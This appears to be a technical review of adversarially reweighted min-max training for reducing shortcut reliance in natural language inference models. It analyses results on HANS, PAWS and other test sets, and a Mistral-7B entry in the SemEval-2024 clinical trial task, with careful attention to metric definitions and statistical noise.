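The idea came from research on fairness. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same objective and the same weight formula, though Korakakis and Vlachos do not cite it. The paper aimed to make classifiers work well for groups defined by race and sex when the model can't use either attribute. Its adversary looks for groups that are "computationally identifiable", meaning that some function the adversary can compute picks out exactly the members of the group.

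In their results, the method's gains depended on this condition. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, AUC for the smallest group rose from 0.875 with ERM to 0.942 with their method. A linear model could recover race from the other census features and the label with 90% accuracy. On criminal records, its accuracy was only 61%, and the method brought no notable gain. With an adversary that saw only race and sex, AUC for the smallest group in the census data was 0.879. It was 0.907 when the adversary also saw the label.

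Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary and warned that a more expressive one risks overfitting to outliers. Their datasets had about 7,000 to 41,000 examples, far fewer than MNLI.

In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) used a generative language model as the adversary. It assigned a probability to each example, and examples that it made more likely than before got more weight. Michel and colleagues note that the set of distributions the adversary can choose from has to include the kinds of test data that matter, but if the set is too large, it will also include data on which no model can do well.

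A year later the same researchers found a simpler design. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, let a classifier-like network output the weights directly and normalised them within each batch. They also penalised uneven weights. If rᵢ is pair i's share of the batch's weight, the adversary maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, \ell_i \;-\; \tau \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \ln r_i$$

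where τ sets the strength of the penalty. An adversary free to choose any shares would make each one proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. With τ at about 0.62, the four-pair batch above would get almost exactly the normalised weights of 0.4 and 2.8. A smaller τ would concentrate the weight further. Korakakis and Vlachos have no such penalty, so beyond the constant of 1, only the auxiliary's capacity and training keep its weights from becoming extreme.

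Michel and colleagues also tested whether a neural adversary is better than one that weights every example separately. They used film reviews in which a meaningless "so," at the start was a strong clue to the label. Accuracy on the worst group was 2.2% with ERM, 28.1% with the best adversary that set separate weights, 50.7% with the neural adversary, and 67.7% when the adversary knew the true groups. Average accuracy fell from 95.1% with ERM to 86.6% with the neural adversary. So an adversary that has to treat similar examples alike can do better on the worst group than one that weights each example freely, although average accuracy may be lower than with ERM.

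### Results on HANS, Symmetric and PAWS

Korakakis and Vlachos compared their method with ERM and five other methods for countering shortcuts. Two of the five require knowing the shortcut. Product of experts trains a model on the shortcut alone and multiplies its predictions with the learner's during training, so the learner mainly learns what the shortcut can't predict. Confidence regularisation discourages overly confident predictions by the learner where the shortcut model is overconfident.

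The other three methods find hard examples without prior knowledge of the shortcut. The first is product of experts with a very small BERT in place of the shortcut model. The second, self-debias, uses a model trained on a small part of the data. The third trains the model again on "forgettable" examples, which it either never classified correctly or classified correctly and later misclassified.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
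|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.4 | 62.6 | 85.7 | 55.1 | 90.8 | 36.0 |
| Min-max | 83.6 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 87.9 | 53.7 |
| Product of experts, known shortcut | 84.2 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 66.2 | – | – |
| Confidence regularisation, known shortcut | 84.3 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 60.5 | 89.1 | 40.0 |
| Product of experts, small BERT | 83.2 | 67.9 | 85.3 | 57.9 | – | – |
| Self-debias | 82.3 | 69.7 | – | – | 85.2 | 57.2 |
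| Forgettable examples | 83.1 | 70.5 | 87.1 | 61.0 | 89.0 | 48.8 |

The method outperformed the other techniques on HANS, but product of experts with a known shortcut scored 3.7 points higher on Symmetric, and Self-debias scored 3.5 points higher on PAWS. These two results conflict with Korakakis and Vlachos's statement in their abstract that the method consistently outperforms other techniques on the adversarial test sets. The scores for the rival methods come from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect different training set-ups.

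In-distribution accuracy fell by 0.8 points on MNLI, 0.3 on FEVER and 2.9 on QQP. Self-debias lost more on QQP, 5.6 points, in exchange for its PAWS score. A score of 53.7% on PAWS is still well below the roughly 69% a model would get by never answering "paraphrase".

The effect on MNLI accuracy is uncertain. The 0.8-point drop comes from the matched development set, but on MNLI's test sets the min-max model beat ERM by 84.8% to 84.1% on the matched genres and by 85.6% to 83.1% on the mismatched ones. It also gained 4.2 and 3.2 points on the hard parts of these test sets. This is useful evidence that the method helps with more than one kind of shortcut, since the hard parts test reliance on clues in the hypothesis rather than on word overlap.

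### Where the gain on HANS comes from

HANS has three parts of equal size, each half entailment and half non-entailment. In the lexical overlap part, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. In the subsequence part, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced". In the constituent part, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

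| Part of HANS | Entailment, ERM | Entailment, min-max | Non-entailment, ERM | Non-entailment, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 98.9 | 91.8 | 51.2 | 71.4 |
| Subsequence | 99.4 | 96.9 | 15.7 | 52.4 |
| Constituent | 99.3 | 97.7 | 10.8 | 20.2 |

On average, accuracy on non-entailments rose from 26% to 48%, and accuracy on entailments fell from 99% to 95%. The learner relies less on overlap than before, but it still wrongly predicts entailment for about half of the non-entailments. (The six min-max scores average 71.7, about a point below the reported total of 72.8. The six ERM scores match their total.)

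McCoy and colleagues had people judge a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored 76%, not far above the min-max model, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Three linguists scored 97%.

The constituent part improved least, by 9.4 points, and a shortage of exceptions in MNLI does not fully explain this. McCoy and colleagues found 58 training pairs that contradict the constituent version of the overlap rule. The same 58 pairs and only 14 others contradict the subsequence version, yet the subsequence part gained 36.7 points.

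The two parts may require different kinds of knowledge. Many subsequence cases depend on which noun is the subject of the verb, and BERT's record on verb agreement suggests that it can identify the subject. The constituent cases depend on particular words, since a clause after "because" is true if the whole sentence is true, while a clause after "if" or "unless" may not be. A few dozen exceptions can't cover many such words, however heavily they are weighted.

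### A planted shortcut and larger models

Korakakis and Vlachos put a prefix in front of every MNLI hypothesis to control the strength of a shortcut. The prefix indicated the correct label with a chosen probability, and otherwise indicated a random one. In the test set the label was always random, so a model that relied on the prefix would do badly. ERM's test accuracy fell rapidly as the prefix became more reliable in training, and the min-max model's fell much less.

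The prefix is an easier problem than word overlap. If it gives the correct label with probability 0.8 and a random label otherwise, it is wrong for about 13% of the pairs. A training set the size of MNLI would then contain more than 50,000 exceptions, compared with 261 for the overlap rule. Averaging the word vectors also preserves the prefix, so the auxiliary can compare it with the label.

Larger models started from higher ERM scores and still improved:

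| Learner | HANS, ERM → min-max | Symmetric, ERM → min-max | PAWS, ERM → min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.6 → 72.8 | 55.1 → 62.5 | 36.0 → 53.7 |
| BERT-large | 71.6 → 77.3 | 60.1 → 69.2 | 38.6 → 57.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 → 79.1 | 67.6 → 73.6 | 38.8 → 56.6 |
| XLNet-large | 76.1 → 78.6 | 68.5 → 76.2 | 44.7 → 62.9 |

On HANS, the gain shrank from 10.2 points to 2.5 as the ERM score rose, and BERT-large with ordinary training did almost as well as BERT-base with the auxiliary. But the gains on PAWS stayed between 17 and 20 points, and those on Symmetric didn't shrink steadily either. Together, these results don't suggest that scale makes the method unnecessary, or that the weights lose their effect in larger models, as they can when a network fits all its training data. *DFKI-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) later applied min-max training to Mistral, a larger language model,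 for a task on clinical trials.

### Transfer to other test sets

To see whether the gains carry over to other data, Korakakis and Vlachos trained BERT on SNLI and measured its accuracy on seven other NLI test sets.

| Test set | Main content | ERM | Min-max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | science questions | 70.14 | 75.19 | +5.05 |
| SPR | properties of the participants in an event | 58.71 | 61.86 | +3.15 |
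| SNLI-hard | SNLI pairs without give-away hypotheses | 81.07 | 81.81 | +0.74 |
| AddOneRTE | adjectives added to nouns | 86.54 | 87.25 | +0.71 |
| FN+ | paraphrases | 53.98 | 54.23 | +0.25 |
| DPR | what a pronoun refers to | 49.92 | 50.16 | +0.24 |
| GLUE diagnostic | a mixture of linguistic phenomena | 55.62 | 55.38 | −0.24 |

The average gain is 1.4 points, and SciTail and SPR account for most of it. Korakakis and Vlachos do not report how much these scores vary across runs. In the main experiments, the standard deviation of the min-max model was 0.2 points on MNLI and 0.6 on FEVER, so the five small changes could be noise. Learned weights are also not necessary for a gain on SciTail, since product of experts with a small BERT gained 3.6 points there.

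The gain on SNLI-hard is surprisingly small, given that the method gained three to four points on MNLI's hard sets. A method that finds shortcuts by itself should also have found the SNLI hypotheses that give away the label. The gain may be smaller because ERM already scored 81% on SNLI-hard, compared with 75% on MNLI's hard sets, so there was less to correct.

Korakakis and Vlachos also tested their method on question answering. In SQuAD, a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. Adversarial SQuAD adds distracting sentences to the passages and has two versions, AddSent and AddOneSent. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

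Min-max training raised F1 from 54.1 to 57.4 on AddSent and from 59.0 to 62.1 on AddOneSent, but lowered it from 88.7 to 86.5 on ordinary SQuAD. Gaining about three points on the distracting passages and losing about two on the normal ones is a less favourable trade-off than on HANS. Product of experts with a small BERT produced nearly the same gains and losses, so the learned weights added about one point at most.

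### Tests of the method's parts

Removing the constant of 1 lets the auxiliary give easy examples zero weight, a version Korakakis and Vlachos call "filtering". It lowered in-distribution accuracy by a further 3.5 to 4.1 points across the three datasets and did slightly worse on HANS, Symmetric and PAWS. The learner evidently learns something from easy examples besides the shortcut.

Another version inverted the weights, so that the pairs with the largest weights received the smallest, and vice versa. In-distribution accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of ERM, but accuracy fell below ERM on all three adversarial sets, by 3.0 points on HANS, 1.9 on Symmetric and 4.8 on PAWS. The paper does not make clear whether the ERM baseline also trained for ten epochs, so extra training might explain the main result by improving the learner on hard examples. The inverted version helps to rule this out as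 the main cause, because it should then have preserved some of the gain.

Inverting the weights did much more damage on SNLI than on MNLI. Accuracy was between 12 and 29 points below ERM on the seven test sets, and on SNLI-hard it dropped from 81.1% to 59.4%. Korakakis and Vlachos do not explain the difference. Most of the gap on SNLI-hard between 59.4% and the 81.8% reached with the right weights therefore comes from the harm done by the inverted weights rather than the benefit of the right ones.

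Accuracy on HANS also depended on the length of the initial ERM training. It was high after two or three epochs and lower with fewer or more. Korakakis and Vlachos attribute this to the losses, which are less informative to the auxiliary if the first stage is too short or too long. An untrained learner does badly on easy and hard examples alike. After long training, BERT fits nearly all of MNLI, so the losses on hard examples no longer stand out.

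They also varied the auxiliary network from one hidden layer to five. As it grew, accuracy on HANS rose up to a point, while accuracy on MNLI fell slightly at first and then more sharply. They report that larger auxiliary networks tended towards the trivial solution of maximising every example's weight.

That observation raises the question of whether the auxiliary's updates account for normalisation. If they did, setting every output to 1 would give the auxiliary no advantage over setting every output to 0.5. The printed algorithm updates the auxiliary with its raw outputs, and only the description of the set-up mentions normalisation. If the updates ignored normalisation, training would push every output towards 1, and faster for pairs with a high loss. Hard examples would then get more weight only while the outputs were still rising.

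The trivial solution can't fully explain this, though. Equal weights would amount to ERM, so accuracy on MNLI should have recovered as the auxiliary grew. Its decline fits better with another risk Korakakis and Vlachos mention, that a very capable auxiliary may overfit to particular high-loss pairs.

### The pairs with the lowest and highest weights

At the end of training on MNLI, the weights formed two main clusters, one low and one high. Lahoti and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their census data, with clusters near 1 and 4. In the examples that Korakakis and Vlachos print, the low weights range from 1.13 to 1.29 and the high weights from 3.34 to 3.69, so a hard pair counts about three times as much as an easy one. This is much smaller than the factor of 44 that equal group weights would give some pairs in MNLI.

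If the clusters lie near 1.2 and 3.5 and normalisation makes the average weight 2, about a third of the pairs must be in the upper cluster. That is far more than the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, which would receive only about 0.1% of the total weight even at 3.5 each. The gain on HANS therefore probably comes largely from other pairs, such as non-entailments with high but incomplete overlap.

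Korakakis and Vlachos present their examples as evidence that the auxiliary correctly identifies easy and hard pairs. Some of the labels don't support this.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Printed label | Weight | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | entailment | 1.13 | no |
| The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | entailment | 1.16 | no |
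| The secretaries encouraged the scientists and the actors. | The secretaries encouraged the actors. | entailment | 1.25 | yes |
| A subcategory of accuracy is consistency. | Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency. | contradiction | 3.34 and 3.41 | yes |
| Some people do I know. | I do know some people. | neutral | 3.65 | doubtful |
| Grace and consistency? | Consistency? | neutral | 3.69 | unclear |

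The first two pairs are not entailments, and both appear word for word in the paper by McCoy and colleagues as examples of where the overlap rule fails. The third pair and another low-weight pair, about an athlete whom some judges admired, also appear there, but as valid entailments. All four look like HANS sentences rather than MNLI training pairs, and Korakakis and Vlachos don't say how they came to be in the table.

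If the auxiliary did score the first two pairs as entailments, their low weights make sense. Averaged word vectors can't distinguish these pairs from valid entailments with the same overlap, and a learner that relies on overlap would also predict entailment, so its loss would be low. In that case, the weights show that the auxiliary responds to overlap and the label, but not that it can recognise a valid inference. Wrong labels can also end up at either end of the scale, because an annotation error gets a low weight if it agrees with the shortcut and a high weight if it contradicts it.

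The pair about accuracy and consistency is a real exception from MNLI, and the method rightly gives it a high weight. It appears twice with slightly different weights, probably because normalisation makes a pair's weight depend on the rest of its batch. The two highest weights in the table went to stranger pairs. "Some people do I know" is odd English, but on its most natural reading it entails "I do know some people". Neither "Grace and consistency?" nor "Consistency?" makes a statement, so any label is arguable.

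The nine printed examples show that the auxiliary sometimes gives its highest weights to pairs whose labels a careful reader would dispute, but they can't show how common such pairs are among the third of MNLI with high weights. Korakakis and Vlachos list noisy labels as a limitation of the method, and Korakakis and colleagues later found that the method did worse than ERM when they deliberately corrupted labels.

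## Clinical trial reports: 1,700 training examples and undisclosed test changes

Korakakis and Vlachos trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs and tested for shortcuts that other researchers had already described. A 2024 competition on clinical trial reports was a harder setting for learned weights because it had only 1,700 training pairs and the organisers kept the details of their test changes secret until testing ended.

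One team in the competition used min-max training on Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. The model's score for reacting correctly to changes of meaning rose from 0.78 to 0.82, and its other two scores stayed the same. When the team also trained on altered statements it had created, the min-max model scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Most of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Because of how the competition computed its scores, the rise to 0.82 may also come from the model answering "contradiction" more often.

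### The test statements and their rewrites

SemEval is a yearly series of language processing competitions. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) takes its premises from 1,000 breast cancer trial reports on a US government register. Each premise is one section of a report: the eligibility criteria, the treatment, the results or the adverse events. Each hypothesis is a short statement about one trial or a comparison of two. There are only two labels, entailment and contradiction, and each covers half of the training pairs.

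The test set has 500 original statements and 5,000 altered ones. The organisers' example starts from the statement "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days," which the trial report entails.

| Intervention | Altered statement | Correct label | Number in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The primary clinical trial's intervention treatment plan has a duration of 14 days." | stays the same | 1,500 |
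| Appended definition | The original plus "Lacks energy refers to whether an individual has/had a lack of energy." | stays the same | 1,500 |
| Numerical paraphrase | "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts 2 weeks." | stays the same | 224 |
| Rephrased contradiction | "The primary clinical trial intervention protocol spans an entire year." | contradiction | 1,500 |
| Numerical contradiction | "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 3 hours." | contradiction | 276 |

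The definitions came from a thesaurus of cancer terms, and ChatGPT wrote the other rewrites, which people then corrected. The organisers applied each intervention to each statement three times. Many statements contain no number, so the numerical sets are much smaller. The organisers didn't alter the training statements, because they didn't want models to learn the patterns of the interventions.

### Consistency and faithfulness on four pairs

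Write u for an original statement and u′ for its altered version, and let f be 1 if the system answers entailment and 0 if it answers contradiction. The published formulas are

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - |f(u_i) - f(u'_i)|\bigr), \qquad \text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |f(u_i) - f(u'_i)|$$

The first sum runs over the N pairs whose correct label stays the same. The second runs over the M pairs whose correct label changes and whose original statement the system labelled correctly. Here are four pairs as an example:

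| Pair | Correct labels, original → altered | System's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment → entailment | entailment → entailment | consistent |
| B | contradiction → contradiction | entailment → entailment | consistent |
| C | entailment → contradiction | entailment → entailment | not faithful |
| D | entailment → contradiction | contradiction → contradiction | left out, since the first answer is wrong |

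Consistency is 2/2, or 1, although both answers for pair B are wrong. Faithfulness is 0/1, or 0.

The official scores seem to follow a simpler rule than the formulas. *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi, 2024) reports that one of the team's models answered contradiction every time. By the formulas, its consistency would be 1 because its answer never changed, and it would have no pairs that count towards faithfulness. It officially scored 0.62 on consistency and 1.00 on faithfulness. Always answering entailment scored 0.38 and 0.00.

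These numbers make sense if the scoring program counts correct answers on the altered statements and ignores those on the originals. Both scores would then be 0.5 on the four pairs above. Consistency would cover every altered statement that has the same label as its original, including false statements rewritten as other false ones. According to the entrants' published label counts, there are about 4,140 such statements, and 38% of them are entailments, which matches the score of 0.38 for always answering entailment.

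Faithfulness would cover the remaining 860 or so, for which the correct answer is always contradiction. A system can therefore raise its faithfulness score just by answering contradiction more often. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024) give this warning about their own results in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*. Without examples in the prompt, their model scored 0.90 on faithfulness and 0.63 on F1. With two examples, it scored 0.83 on faithfulness and 0.71 on F1. Consistency was 0.72 both times.

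F1, the third score, uses only the 500 original statements. It combines precision (the share of the system's entailment answers that are right) with recall (the share of true entailments it finds). The organisers call their measure macro F1, which averages the F1 of both labels. But a baseline that always answers entailment scored 0.67, which is the F1 for entailment alone; its macro F1 would be 0.33. An F1 of 0.75 is therefore only eight points above a baseline that never reads the premise.

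### Mistral-7B with an auxiliary network

Bhuvanesh Verma and Lisa Raithel describe their min-max entry in *DFKI-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*. They chose Mistral-7B because it had the highest F1 (0.69) of the models they tried without training. For each pair, they asked the model whether the premise implies the hypothesis and trained it to generate "Yes" or "No".

Updating seven billion parameters on 1,700 pairs would be expensive, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each weight matrix W of the model and learns a correction to it:

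$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

A has r rows and B has r columns, so their product has the same shape as W but far fewer free parameters. Verma and Raithel set r to 32 and α to 64. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while its A and B together have about 262,000. Verma and Raithel trained 85 million parameters in total.

Training had up to three stages:

1. Fine-tune on MedNLI, a set of pairs based on patients' medical notes, without its neutral pairs.
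2. Fine-tune on the 1,700 clinical trial pairs, with or without the auxiliary.
3. In some versions, fine-tune again on perturbed copies of the training statements.

The auxiliary works as in Korakakis and Vlachos's method and has two hidden layers, with 1,024 and 64 units. Normalising the weights keeps the objective from collapsing into ERM. Verma and Raithel don't mention this step, but they followed the earlier implementation and may have kept it.

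Two other differences from the original method could matter. Korakakis and Vlachos first trained their learner on the target dataset, but Verma and Raithel describe their main min-max model as trained only on MedNLI when the auxiliary started. A high loss could then simply result from the model's lack of training on trial reports. Their training was also short, with batches of four pairs and at most 1,000 updates.

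### Acronyms and numbers

Verma and Raithel had to guess what the secret test changes would be, and they prepared two kinds of perturbed data.

The first targets medical acronyms. They found 358 training hypotheses with an acronym that appears in a large inventory of medical abbreviations, and added the most fitting long form in brackets, so that "MI" would become "MI (myocardial infarction)". They checked the long forms by hand and got 352 new examples with unchanged labels. They also made 181 examples with flipped labels by adding the least fitting long form instead. The 533 examples are almost balanced, with 271 contradictions and 262 entailments.

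The second kind changes numbers. A program found ages, doses, durations, laboratory values and other medical details in the hypotheses. Verma and Raithel then increased or decreased the numbers, or reversed a comparison, such as changing "lower" to "higher". This gave 355 examples, 353 of them labelled contradiction. The imbalance is hard to avoid because changing a number usually makes a true statement false but rarely makes a false one true.

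This numerical data therefore contains many number changes that reverse the label but almost none that preserve it, as changing "14 days" to "2 weeks" would. A model trained on it could learn that an unfamiliar number means contradiction.

### Matched comparisons

The effect of the auxiliary is clearest in models that otherwise had the same training data. All of the following started with MedNLI.

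| Training on trial reports | Perturbed data | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Min-max | none | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Min-max, tuned settings | none | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary | acronyms and numbers | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Min-max, tuned settings | acronyms and numbers | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Verma and Raithel take the second row as a sign that min-max training made the model more robust to changes of meaning. The third row weakens this interpretation. The tuned version had the best F1 of all their models on the 200 development statements (0.77), but it only matched ordinary training on all three test scores. With perturbed data, the min-max model scored two points lower than ordinary training in F1 and consistency, and the same in faithfulness. This comparison is less clean because the min-max model had used the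 auxiliary in both its second and third stages.

Faithfulness is scored on about 860 altered statements, so a gain of four points is about 34 answers. These statements are rewrites of only 250 originals, and a model that misreads a trial report will probably get several rewrites of the same statement wrong. The 860 answers are therefore not independent, which makes it harder to rule out chance. If all rewrites of a statement were right or wrong together, the gain would amount to ten original statements.

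Both models answered the same test, so the uncertainty depends on how often they disagree. Let d be the share of statements that exactly one of the two models gets right, δ the difference between their scores, and n the number of independent statements. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

Verma and Raithel don't report d, so the table below tries two values for it.

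| Disagreement between the models | Standard error if all 860 rewrites are independent | Standard error if rewrites of one statement go together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |

A difference of about two standard errors is the usual threshold for taking a result seriously. The four-point gain is between 1.4 and 3.7 standard errors, depending on the assumptions, and the more realistic assumptions are closer to those in the right-hand column. These figures also exclude variation between training runs. Verma and Raithel generated answers repeatedly and took a majority vote, but they report only one score per trained model.

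The two-point losses with perturbed data are even weaker evidence. If the models disagreed on 15% of the 500 original statements, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.7 points, and the uncertainty in F1 should be similar. So the results don't show that min-max training does harm when combined with perturbed data, but they give no sign of a benefit either.

### Which perturbations helped with which test changes

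Verma and Raithel also report scores for each kind of intervention, which show whether training on one kind of change carries over to another. The base model in this table had ordinary training on MedNLI and the trial reports.

| Training | Appended definitions, F1 | Paraphrases, F1 | Numerical paraphrases, F1 | Numerical contradictions, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
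| Base + acronyms | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Base + numbers | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Base + both | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Min-max + both | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

(The layout of their table seems to put the last column under F1. But all 276 numerical contradictions have the same label, so the F1 for entailment on them would be 0, and the numbers fit faithfulness.)

Acronym training raised F1 on appended definitions by seven points and lowered the score on numerical contradictions by six. Numerical training did not change the score on numerical contradictions, which stayed at 0.88, although its examples used almost exactly that kind of change.

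Similarity of form may explain acronym training's seven-point gain on definitions, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gains overall. An acronym's long form in brackets and an appended definition both add explanatory text, usually without changing the label. Numerical training adds no explanatory text, yet it also gained four points on definitions. On numerical paraphrases, acronym training gained five points and numerical training only two. If similarity of form were the main cause, numerical training should have gained more there.

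A shift in how often the model answers entailment fits more of the results. Verma and Raithel report both consistency and F1 for each intervention, and if consistency is accuracy, the two scores determine how many entailment answers the model gave. On that assumption, the base model answered entailment for only about 21% of the statements with appended definitions, although half of them are entailments. Acronym training raised this to about 26%, and training on both kinds of perturbed data raised it to about 36%. Answering entailment more often improves results on the definitions, where the base model did so too rarely, but worsens them on numerical contradictions, where entailment is always wrong.

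Results on numerical paraphrases show the same pattern. With acronym training, accuracy on them stayed at 0.68 while F1 for entailment rose from 0.54 to 0.59. The model found more of the true entailments but wrongly accepted about as many more contradictions. Faithfulness over the whole test set fell from 0.78 to 0.74, again as expected from a model that answers entailment more often. In a version without MedNLI, it fell from 0.75 to 0.71.

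The label proportions in the perturbed data don't explain the shift. Together, the two sets are 70% contradictions, which should have made the model answer contradiction more often, but on the definitions it did so less often. With the numerical data alone, where nearly every label is contradiction, faithfulness rose by one point and F1 fell by two. Both changes are in the expected direction but tiny.

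The order of training may have contributed. When Verma and Raithel mixed the perturbed data with the original pairs in one stage, F1 was 0.74, faithfulness 0.78 and consistency 0.68. When they saved the perturbed data for a final stage, the scores were 0.76, 0.75 and 0.70. The data a model sees last may have more influence on how readily it answers "entailment". But these differences are again two or three points, from single runs.

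Chance could explain the drop on numerical contradictions. Only about 110 of them count towards faithfulness, so the six-point drop is about seven answers. They may come from as few as 37 original statements. If each model answered all rewrites of an original the same way, and the models disagreed on 10% of the originals, the standard error of the difference would be about five points. An unlucky training run is an unlikely cause, because all three models with acronym training scored 0.82 or 0.83 and both models without it scored 0.88. But all five were tested on the same few statements, so the choice of statements could still explain the drop.

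On definitions, the share of true entailments that the model recognised rose from about 30% to about 50% with both kinds of data. This gain is too large to be a sampling accident, since the standard error would be only about four points even if the model always got all three rewrites of a statement right or all three wrong. Adding the auxiliary for min-max training lowered the share to about 40% and reduced entailment from 36% of the model's answers back to about 28%.

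### The pairs that the auxiliary found hard

The weights may explain why min-max training made the model answer contradiction more often. Verma and Raithel compared them with data maps, another way of finding hard examples. A data map records the probability the model gives an example's correct label after each training epoch. The average of these probabilities is the model's confidence in the example, and their spread is the example's variability. Low-confidence examples are hard to learn, and high-variability examples are ambiguous.

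They used two methods to select hard pairs from those the model got wrong. The weight method took pairs with weights above the average for wrong answers, and the data map method took pairs with confidence below the average for wrong answers. The methods picked 190 and 179 pairs, respectively, with 96 in common. For easy pairs, they took correct answers with low weights (670) or high confidence (666), with 322 in common.

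Both methods choose hard pairs only from the model's wrong answers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If each method took about half of the wrong answers, there were about 370 of them, and random selections from those would share about 92 pairs, close to the actual 96. Random selections of the same sizes from all 1,700 pairs would share only about 20. For the easy pairs, the expected overlap is about 335 and the actual one is 322. Among pairs the model got right, and among those it got wrong, a pair's weight therefore seems almost unrelated to the model's confidence in it.

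The estimate of 370 wrong answers also means the model still got about a fifth of its training pairs wrong after three epochs. The theory that weights lose their effect once a large model fits all its training data therefore doesn't apply here.

Label and report section are much better guides to the weights than confidence is:

| | All training pairs | Easy by weight | Easy by data map | Hard by weight | Hard by data map |
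|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,700 | 670 | 666 | 190 | 179 |
| Entailments | 50% | 75% | 45% | 22% | 32% |
| Pairs about adverse events | 29% | 4% | 25% | 60% | 34% |

The model was confidently right about 169 pairs on adverse events, but only 26 pairs on adverse events were among those with low weights. The auxiliary network apparently gave high weights to adverse events and contradictions as whole classes, including many pairs that were easy for the model. The weights act somewhat like group weights, as one would expect from such a small network, but the groups have little to do with any shortcut.

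Extra weight on contradictions should make a model answer contradiction more often. That would raise faithfulness, where contradiction is always correct, even if the model understood the statements no better. It would also explain why the min-max model answered entailment less often on the appended definitions. This is a conjecture, because Verma and Raithel don't report how often the min-max model without perturbed data gave each answer.

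They did find signs that the model had learned a familiar shortcut, linking word overlap between premise and hypothesis with entailment. Overlap was higher among the pairs that both methods classified as easy than among the hard ones, and 72% of the easy pairs were entailments. They suggest that replacing words with synonyms in high-overlap pairs might weaken the link.

In the ten hardest pairs, the model's most common mistake was misreading the structure of the reports. A trial often has two groups of patients, called cohorts, and when comparing two trials, the model often mistook the first trial's second cohort for the second trial. Other hard pairs required calculations with many numbers. The 1,700 training pairs contain few examples of any one kind of calculation for the weights to emphasise.

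### Other entrants and later results

Jullien and colleagues list the official results of 25 systems. The table compares some of them with the two constant answers and the untrained Mistral models that Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues tested.

| System | Trained for the task? | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always entailment | no | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Always contradiction | no | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
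| Mistral-7B | no | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | no | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B, min-max (Verma and Raithel) | yes | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B (LMU-BioNLP) | yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (Lisbon Computational Linguists) | yes | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| SOLAR, 10.7 billion parameters (NYCU-NLP) | yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 (Edinburgh Clinical NLP) | no | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

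The untrained Mistral-7B was close to a system that always answers entailment. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, was only three points behind the min-max system in F1 and two in consistency. The min-max system's advantage over it was mostly in faithfulness, which a tendency to answer contradiction can inflate. GPT-4 beat the min-max system on all three scores without being trained for the task. The choice of model and its earlier training mattered far more than the auxiliary, which at best added four points to one score.

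Two other teams trained Mistral models of the same size on examples generated by language models. Both of their systems had higher faithfulness and consistency than the min-max system. They differ from it in too many ways to isolate the cause, but generated examples are at least a serious alternative to reweighting when the training set is small. Jullien and colleagues found that systems with additional training data scored on average 5.6 points higher in F1, 13.2 in faithfulness and 6.2 in consistency. The systems also used different models, so these averages may overstate the benefit of additional data.

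Extra data can also lower scores on the original statements. Smilga (2024), in *TüDuo at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, trained Google's Flan-T5 XL on the original pairs and more than 6,000 generated ones. The system ranked in the top ten on all three scores, but adding generated data tended to lower its F1. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DKE Research at SemEval 2024 Task 2*, used a much smaller model, DeBERTa. They replaced medical vocabulary in the training statements and added a separate task on numerical reasoning, and scored 0.74 on F1, 0.80 on faithfulness and 0.75 on consistency.

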